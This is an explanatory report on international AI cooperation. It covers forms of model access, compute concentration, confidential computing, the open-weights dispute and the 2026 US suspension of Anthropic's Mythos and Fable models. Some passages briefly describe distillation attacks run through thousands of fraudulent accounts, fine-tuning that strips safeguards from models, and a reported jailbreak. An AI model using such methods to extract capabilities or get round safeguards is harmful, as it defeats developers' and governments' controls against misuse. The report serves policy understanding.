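# International cooperation on AI development: agreements to share models, and standing forums

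## What could be shared, who holds it and what cooperation is for

International cooperation on AI development means states trying to build, obtain, test or restrain the most capable AI systems together. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make these systems, and most other governments depend on those companies. Cooperation takes two main forms. A model-sharing agreement gives a government, or users it chooses, defined access to a model it did not build. A standing forum is a body with a continuing mandate in which states meet regularly to discuss AI.

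### Models, training and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did one job each. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, code and images. The model predicts each next piece from what came before, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Further training on set tasks and human judgements then teaches the model to follow instructions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, but they fit on a few disks, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.

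Training takes computing power, or compute, supplied by thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the projected cost of a leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips at $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in the same years. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so a country of five million people that wanted its own frontier model would have to pay as much as one of three hundred million. Running a finished model also takes chips, but that cost grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use. Once a model has been trained, letting another country use it adds only the cost of running it.

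Most people who use a frontier model never touch its weights. They send a request to servers that the provider controls and get an answer back. The provider can log the request, refuse it or close the account. This is hosted access. A holder of the weights runs the model on machines of their own, out of the developer's sight, and can copy it or train it further on local data. (Several arrangements lie between these two.)

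According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a country that holds a model's weights can keep sensitive data within its borders, and the producer cannot revoke its access. But further training can also remove the safeguards against misuse, and the producer can neither see the misuse nor intervene. Holding the weights does not make a country self-sufficient, because it still needs chips to run the model and, although it can adapt the model, it cannot reproduce it without the training data and methods.

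### How concentrated development is

According to the usual figures, which come from the same panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and everybody else had 10%. These closely match the research group Epoch AI's earlier figures for May 2025, which were 74.5% for the United States, 14.1% for China and 4.8% for the European Union. People who repeat the numbers tend to omit the Epoch researchers' warning that their data covered only 10–20% of all AI computing capacity, and that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more.

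A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, used customs records and domestic production figures to work out where the chips went. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The two estimates agree on the American share even though their methods have different weaknesses. The Chinese share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure). Its median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's total.

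Ownership is as concentrated as location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of these models, so a government that promises another government access to a model is usually promising something a company owns.

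Other states have some leverage. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. One European company, ASML, supplies most of the machines that print the finest circuits. Countries without large clusters can also rent computing power abroad. However, neither this leverage nor rented computing power gives them a frontier model of their own, and renting leaves them vulnerable to the provider's decisions.

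Abecassis and colleagues describe these countries as choosing between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks having its data copied, its service cut off or the newest capabilities withheld, but one that holds back risks falling behind in productivity, science and military strength. Their memo argues for a joint frontier project among middle-sized economies, so they had reason to present the alternatives as bleak. Still, the UN panel, which makes no policy recommendations, took a similar view of dependency: countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

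### Chinese open-weight models

A third option is open-weight models, which come largely from China and whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a longer possible Chinese lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the tests chosen and the date.

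Any sharing agreement has to offer at least as much as a free model that is some months behind the best and that no supplier can switch off. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggested that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

Abecassis and colleagues raise two objections to relying on open-weight models. The first is that licences can restrict use. The licence for Llama, Meta's American open-weight model, barred most military applications. The second is that once open models approach capabilities that threaten national security, agencies in the developers' host states will press to stop their release. The second objection seems weightier, because users can keep a model they have downloaded but have no guarantee that the next one will be released.

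### Proposals for new institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was an influential early account of what states might do together. Written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, it listed the tasks that might require international cooperation and grouped them under four institutional models, each with precedents.

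| Proposed body | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to agreement on opportunities and risks | The climate panel IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart IPBES | Thin research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The civil aviation body ICAO; the nuclear agency IAEA | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology |
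| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of dangerous technology; recipients' lack of skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Do joint research on making AI safe | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from them |

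The Collaborative comes closest to a model-sharing agreement. Ho and colleagues imagined states pooling money with development programmes, buying access from the frontier companies or paying for suitable systems, and pricing the result so that poorer countries could afford it. More speculatively, they thought membership could reward states for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They acknowledged that lack of access is far from the most fundamental obstacle keeping poor countries from benefiting, and they did not know whether such a body would do more good than other development programmes.

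A year later, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gave a cautious first official answer. It was the final report of an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General had formed in October 2023, and it made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. These recommendations adopt nearly all of the 2023 paper's proposal for an expert commission and parts of its access programme. The fund would help countries to obtain shared computing power and a repository of models, though the report explicitly does not promise the advanced computing resources that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire".

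The advisory body did not propose an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. It found that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It said some developments might change this assessment, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain. The General Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue.

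### Binding, voluntary, peaceful, responsible

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but a government can drop a declaration or a code of conduct without breaching a legal duty. Many commitments on AI are voluntary in this way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the forums of summer 2026, includes two American examples. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, rests on a nonbinding declaration with 24 signatories. Under an executive order of June 2026, the federal government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but the order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

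An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to its effect. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, those that fall short lose reputation, and many non-member states follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty, but Ho and colleagues cite it as a case where states failed to agree on verification.

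The term "peaceful" comes from arms control. The United Nations advisory body recalled that states had limited the spread of nuclear and other weapons while promoting peaceful uses of the underlying technologies, and it listed "international cooperation for peaceful uses of AI" among the possible functions of a future agency. For its proposed AI office it used the narrower term "civilian applications". Both terms exclude weapons and military use. The body conceded that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for general-purpose AI than for aircraft and ships. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is equally useful to a hospital's security staff and an army's hackers.

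"Responsible" is looser still. Official texts tend to use it alongside "safe, secure and trustworthy", the phrase in the title of a 2024 General Assembly resolution, and to tie it to human rights and the UN's development goals. The advisory body admitted that standards-setters have no agreed definitions for terms as basic as fairness, safety and transparency. Ho and colleagues offer something more concrete. They count as responsible practice:

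- training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities and make systems more reliable;
- risk assessments before training or release;
- protection against misuse and against theft of the weights;
- monitoring after release.

An inspector could check most of that list, which is more than anyone can say of "trustworthy".

### Four aims, and a conflict between two of them

Cooperation can serve four aims. The first is wider access, which gives countries that did not build advanced AI the use of it, or the computing power, money and skills behind it. This is generally called benefit sharing. The second is shared safety knowledge, which covers test results, research and warnings about incidents. The third is restraint in dangerous development, with states or companies holding back from building or releasing certain systems. The fourth is enough trust between rivals in each other's conduct that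 neither feels forced to race.

Parties rank these purposes differently. Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the UN dialogue of July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A related disagreement concerns export controls. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), most of them from Chinese institutions, treat such controls as a zero-sum policy that damages trust and leaves less room for cooperation. Ho and colleagues had earlier listed control over chips and other inputs among the possible ways to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

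Access and restraint are the aims that conflict most directly. Suppose the Collaborative distributes a model that finds and repairs security flaws in power grids and hospitals, one of the protective uses Ho and colleagues had in mind. Poorer countries would gain most because they have the fewest security engineers, but the same model could be used to find flaws to attack. If fifty governments receive the weights, the weights are only as secure as the least careful government keeps them, and no one can recall the copies. Hosted access lowers that risk but restores the dependency the programme was meant to end. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding states likely to use the technology in non-peaceful ways, or admitting only those that accept a governance regime. Access would then depend on restraint, and some of the countries in greatest need might not qualify.

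### Five tests

Arrangements as different as a software licence and a UN assembly need common measures. Five will serve.

1. Do the actors who matter join? The answer depends on the aim. Restraint needs the United States, China and their companies. For access, the countries at the other end matter more: the UN advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found seven countries that were party to all of them and 118 that were party to none.
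2. Does the body deliver what it promised? Founding documents are a poor guide. The pooling of nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes, the advisory body noted, "did not work out as planned".
3. Does it change conduct? A company that signs a pledge to test its models may have tested them anyway, so the comparison has to be with what would have happened without the pledge.
4. Does it survive a quarrel? Friendly governments rarely need the protective clauses in an agreement. A state with hosted access is especially exposed, since its supplier can end the service at once.
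5. Does it act in time? One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a standard that takes two years to negotiate would arrive when AI could handle tasks roughly ten to sixty times as long as at the start.

There is a tradeoff between wide membership and speed. Ho and colleagues suggested that small groups of frontier or like-minded states might have to deal with urgent risks first, and that broad membership matters more when the goal is long-term consensus. They also warned that a group that forms early may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

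## Forms of model access, from supervised use to a full copy

An agreement to share a model has to specify what the recipient gets, which can range from an account on the developer's servers to a copy of the weights that nobody can take back. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reproduces an early ranking of the steps in between, by Solaiman (2023), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar table. Both rank the ways companies release models to customers. Governments have some further options because they can build data centres, vouch for users and sign multi-year contracts.

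### Six forms of access

In hosted use, the recipient pays a subscription or a price per request and needs no AI chips. The provider can log requests and close accounts. It can also limit the volume of requests, look for unusual activity, investigate abuse, retire the model or update its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks), as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The provider can withdraw access immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily switched off two new models for every customer worldwide after an American order. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the order required a licence for access by any foreign person.

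In trusted-partner access, the developer withholds a model from the public, or delays its release, but lets approved governments and organisations use it on the same servers as ordinary hosted use. Their staff pass identity checks, and the contract names the permitted tasks. Some partners may need looser safeguards, since a security team cannot test a repair with a model that blocks every question about attacks. A stolen login does more damage than in ordinary hosted use. A partner also has more to lose from a dispute with the provider's government, because it has no equally good service to switch to.

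A recipient can also adapt a model without holding a copy of it. In hosted fine-tuning, the recipient uploads examples, such as several thousand radiology reports in its own language, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them and runs it on the provider's machines. The International AI Safety Report gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model that offered this. Testers working under agreements with developers may need other forms of deeper access, such as versions with the safeguards off or readings of the model's internal activity. Neither arrangement transfers the weights, but the provider of a fine-tuned model sees the training examples as well as the requests, and a tester learns a good deal about how the model works.

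When data may not leave the recipient's country, the provider's model can run on machines there in a sealed deployment, with encryption preventing the recipient from accessing the weights. The two sides agree on what the provider sees, which could be full logs or only a daily count of requests. The provider can end access by not renewing a licence key. The recipient normally buys or rents the machines, so it pays for the chips even when they are idle at night.

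China may soon regulate the installation of its models abroad more strictly than online access to them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft export controls that cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempt access through websites, apps and other online services. Under such rules, a Chinese company could keep serving a foreign hospital over the internet but might need permission to install the same model on the hospital's own computers.

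Under a weights licence, the provider gives the files to a government, and a contract limits who may use them, where and for what. The government can run the model with no outside connection, retrain it and examine its workings. The provider sees only what the government chooses to report. The provider can end the contract and demand deletion, but has no good way to confirm that every copy is gone. Public examples of foreign governments receiving frontier weights this way are hard to find. The closest thing to a legal template was a rule on licences for exporting weights, which the United States issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one. The exemption for weaker closed models has some logic,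 since restricting their weights achieves little when a better model is freely available.

When a model's weights are open, anyone can download its files. Users can adapt the model for another purpose, combine it with others, connect it to tools and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. They can also improve its performance in a neglected language or audit it independently. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, mainly because they perform well at little or no cost. Access to open weights may not make a mid-sized country independent, however. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans would replace one dependency with another if they adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically.

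| Form | What the recipient can do | What the provider sees | Can the provider withdraw it? | What could leak | Who pays for computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Send requests and use the answers | Requests and answers | Yes, at once | The recipient's data; some of the model's abilities, through distillation | The provider, which recovers the cost in its price |
| Trusted-partner access | Use a model that others cannot get, for agreed tasks | Requests, answers and who the users are | Yes, at once | The same, plus logins to a more dangerous model | The provider, which may charge or subsidise the partner |
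| Hosted fine-tuning and tester access | Adapt the model or study its workings | Requests, and any training examples | Yes, at once, along with any adapted version | Training examples; knowledge of the model's workings | The provider, which usually charges for fine-tuning |
| Sealed deployment | Run the model on home soil without reading its weights | What the contract allows, from full logs to a simple count | Yes, when the licence key expires | The weights, if someone breaks the protection; abilities, through distillation | The recipient |
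| Licensed weights | Run, alter and examine the model offline | Only what the recipient reports | On paper only | The weights, through theft or carelessness | The recipient |
| Open weights | Run, alter, examine and redistribute the model | Nothing | No | The weights are already public; altered copies can spread | Each user |

### Distillation

Even hosted access lets an engineer copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through a method called distillation. The engineer collects the stronger model's answers to a large set of questions, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains a second model to produce the same text. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

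*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much one model can learn from another's outputs. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and bare answers raised it only to 3.4%. On MATH, a test with much harder problems, worked solutions produced 12–16% accuracy, not far above the 11% from bare answers. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore came from the reasoning in the solutions, and the small model learned easy material far better than hard material. A larger model would presumably learn more.

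Companies now distill their rivals' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers. In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the same month, describes an attempt to extract reasoning that its models' answers normally leave out.

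It is less clear how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had made innovations of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who does not play down the threat, wrote in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

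A model trained on a shared model's answers is unlikely to acquire its safeguards along with its abilities. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that "capability is more portable than control". A sharing agreement therefore needs to specify whether the recipient may train its own models on the answers. It also needs to allow some tolerance in monitoring for such training. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills, and a national health service using the model to write discharge summaries would send much the same pattern.

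### Running a model without reading its weights

Sealed deployment depends on hardware that can use the weights without showing them to the owner of the machine. Engineers call the protected zone a trusted execution environment, and the general technique confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current version. A sealed deployment built on it could work like this:

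1. The server starts in a protected mode and encrypts its memory with keys that the operating system and the data centre's staff never hold.
2. The hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. The provider checks the signature from abroad and so knows which program is running. This check is called attestation.
3. If the measurement is right, the provider releases the key that unlocks the weights. They cross the links between processor and AI chips, and between one chip and another, in encrypted form.
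4. Users send in requests and get answers. The provider renews the licence for as long as the agreement lasts.

Military and other isolated sites can't rely on a permanent connection. For them, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests licences that the machine checks offline and that someone renews periodically, by physical delivery if necessary. If a licence ran out, the machine would slow down or stop.

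Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Gomes wrote in April 2026 that most confidential computing still ran on ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid reported that protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips slowed a well-configured model by about 1–3%. Poor configurations slowed it by 30–40%, and protection slowed training by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

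Published accounts disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, but according to *CloakLM* (2026) they are stored as plain values, and access rules only keep unauthorised software from reading them. The difference matters when the recipient is a government with the machine in its own building, skilled engineers and plenty of time. Outsiders also struggle to check the design because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found, Nvidia has left the roles of several security components largely undocumented. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists confidential computing for AI among the work to be done.

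As of 2026, the technology is fast enough for everyday use and probably secure enough to keep out a curious data-centre operator, but nobody has shown that it would stop a determined state. That may be enough between allies, since a government caught breaking the seal would be unlikely to get the next model. The technology does not protect against distillation, because the recipient still sees the model's answers. A provider that receives only a count of requests will also find distillation harder to notice.

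### The dispute over open weights

The argument over published weights intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, approached the performance of the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its release prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

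Gomes had argued in April that restricting the publication of model weights may weaken safety. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips, so published weights are one of the few ways most states can get their own system. If governments block that option without offering supervised access, Gomes expects demand to move to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers under little oversight. Restricting publication would also solve only part of the problem, because further training can weaken a closed model's safeguards too, wherever the provider offers fine-tuning. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips and have an international body oversee them.

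The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions on chips and workplace AI tools, but not what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights. Gomes also concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme, and those are the cases that most worry people who favour such limits.

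Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper made a different argument for open weights in The Wire China in June 2026. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, so American and Chinese testers could examine each other's models without trusting each other or building special facilities. The US government's testing centre has already examined DeepSeek's models in this way. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group as a first step. Open weights seem to offer a real advantage for verification, but the test results cover only the version that the developer published. Altered copies may behave differently, and a tester who finds a dangerous ability after release can warn people about it but cannot take the model back.

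The main objection to releasing weights is that a release cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse as a shared international concern for this reason and because the risks cross borders. It also describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that a broad community will find and fix more flaws.

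Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defence would take years. The letter is more convincing about software, where a repair can reach millions of machines within days. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access, and free models undercut that business. Several of the letter's signatories sell the chips and servers on which people run free models.

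The two sides are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter also supports rigorous testing, with protections that respond to demonstrated harms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, with more openness for models that meet set safety criteria and less where there is a credible threat of misuse. Because released weights cannot be recalled, testing before release looks like the best safeguard, and it could exempt the weaker models that most users depend on. But Amodei admits that testing would have to be global and include China. In August 2026, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

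### One country, two uses

Suppose a mid-sized country wants a frontier model for its 50,000 clinicians and its small cyber-defence agency. It would do better with a separate arrangement for each.

Hospitals want help with letters, summaries of records and clinical guidelines. The records are private, the service has to run every day for years, and a model some months behind the best can probably do most of the work. An open-weight model run on domestic servers and further trained in the national language suits these needs well.

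The size of the model sets the minimum number of chips. In a common compressed format each weight takes four bits, so 120 billion weights take about 60 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid ran a model of that size on a single B200, an Nvidia chip with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The number of users determines how many more chips are needed. If each clinician makes 20 requests a day and an average answer is 500 tokens (word fragments), the hospitals need 500 million tokens a day. Over ten working hours that is about 14,000 tokens a second, and perhaps 28,000 at the busiest times. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the ministry needs 28 chips, or four servers with eight chips each. A backup site of the same size would bring the total to 64 chips. The real figure could easily be three times as high or a third as high, but a country of this size could afford it either way.

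If trials showed that the open model missed things a frontier model caught, the ministry could pay for a sealed deployment instead. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, so this estimate uses Kimi K3 as a guide. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Eight B200 chips have 1,464 gigabytes of memory, which leaves too little room for the users' requests, so a single copy needs about sixteen. With a model that large, each chip might process only 300 tokens a second. The hospitals would then need six copies, or 96 chips, at each site.

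Cyber defence can't wait several months for an open model to catch up, because attackers can download that model too. Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, poses a major cyberattack risk for this reason, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The agency needs the newest model early enough to find and repair flaws before others can exploit them, and trusted-partner access on the provider's servers is the form that offers this. The agency's users are few and easy to vet. If it runs 200 automated agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, it needs 10,000 tokens a second, or about 33 chips by the same assumption. It might use them heavily for a week after a new model comes out and then hardly at all, so paying by use makes sense.

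The provider's logs, stored on a foreign company's servers, would then amount to a list of the country's unrepaired weaknesses. The contract should limit who can read them and how long the provider keeps them. The agency also needs a fallback in case access ends. The hospitals' reserve site has 32 chips, enough to run two copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 and generate about 9,600 tokens a second, which is nearly what the agency wants. But hospitals are a frequent target of cyberattacks, and they might need their reserve on the same day as the agency.

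## Access granted and withdrawn between allies in 2026

In early June 2026 the American developer Anthropic offered one of its most capable models to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It had to withdraw the offer within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The US Commerce Department had barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from using the model because of a suspected weakness in a different version. The order lasted 18 days. The episode is the best evidence so far of what happens to trusted-partner access when the supplier's government reverses its policy.

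### From Project Glasswing to the June order

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 companies and institutions access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. By the start of June, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

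The programme began with American participants. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about this. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

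A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, cites people close to the matter as saying that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

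At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

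Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. American export rules treat use by a foreigner on American soil as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company would have needed to check each user's nationality on the spot and had no reliable way to do so. Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. ENISA did not keep access, and Techzine, a European technology site, found no published criteria for who did.

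### Évian and the return of access

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the letter. Several delegations raised the problem with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. One source said these partners could be countries or companies. Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and the Americans refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

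Washington eased the ban on 26 June, but only within the United States. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 organisations qualified, all of them American, according to a source in a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post published as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The State of AI, a news site, reported that an annex named them and that their foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

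The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed who should have it.

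### What became of the trusted partners

Governments do not seem to have reached a public agreement at Évian. The EU resumed negotiations with the company. On 1 July a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said Brussels hoped to intensify those talks and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on the 10th. This was about ten weeks after the ban ended, a wait roughly four times as long as the ban itself. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA could not use it.

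President Trump's executive order of 2 June used "trusted partner" in a different sense, to describe organisations that would receive a new model after federal agencies but before the public. The category is intended for operators of American infrastructure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies must help to get AI security tools.

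It is unclear who admits members to this programme. In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed explicit government approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". After the events of June, companies could reasonably doubt how voluntary it was.

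The White House completed a framework for the programme in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but that companies were unsure how to get it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

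A month later, the programme still had no admission criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for which models the programme covers and decides which models meet it. The proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria based on what an applicant does. These criteria would help American utilities most, but allies could also use them when applying.

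### The administration's case and its critics

In June an administration official told Axios that another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release, without success. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Elly Rostoum writes for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, that the White House later called the controls "a last resort", prompted by a warning from "a highly credible trusted partner". The partner was Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

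This stemmed from a fear that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The NSA had seen what Mythos could do in authorised tests on its own networks. According to the trade publication GovConWire, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had described the model breaking into classified systems.

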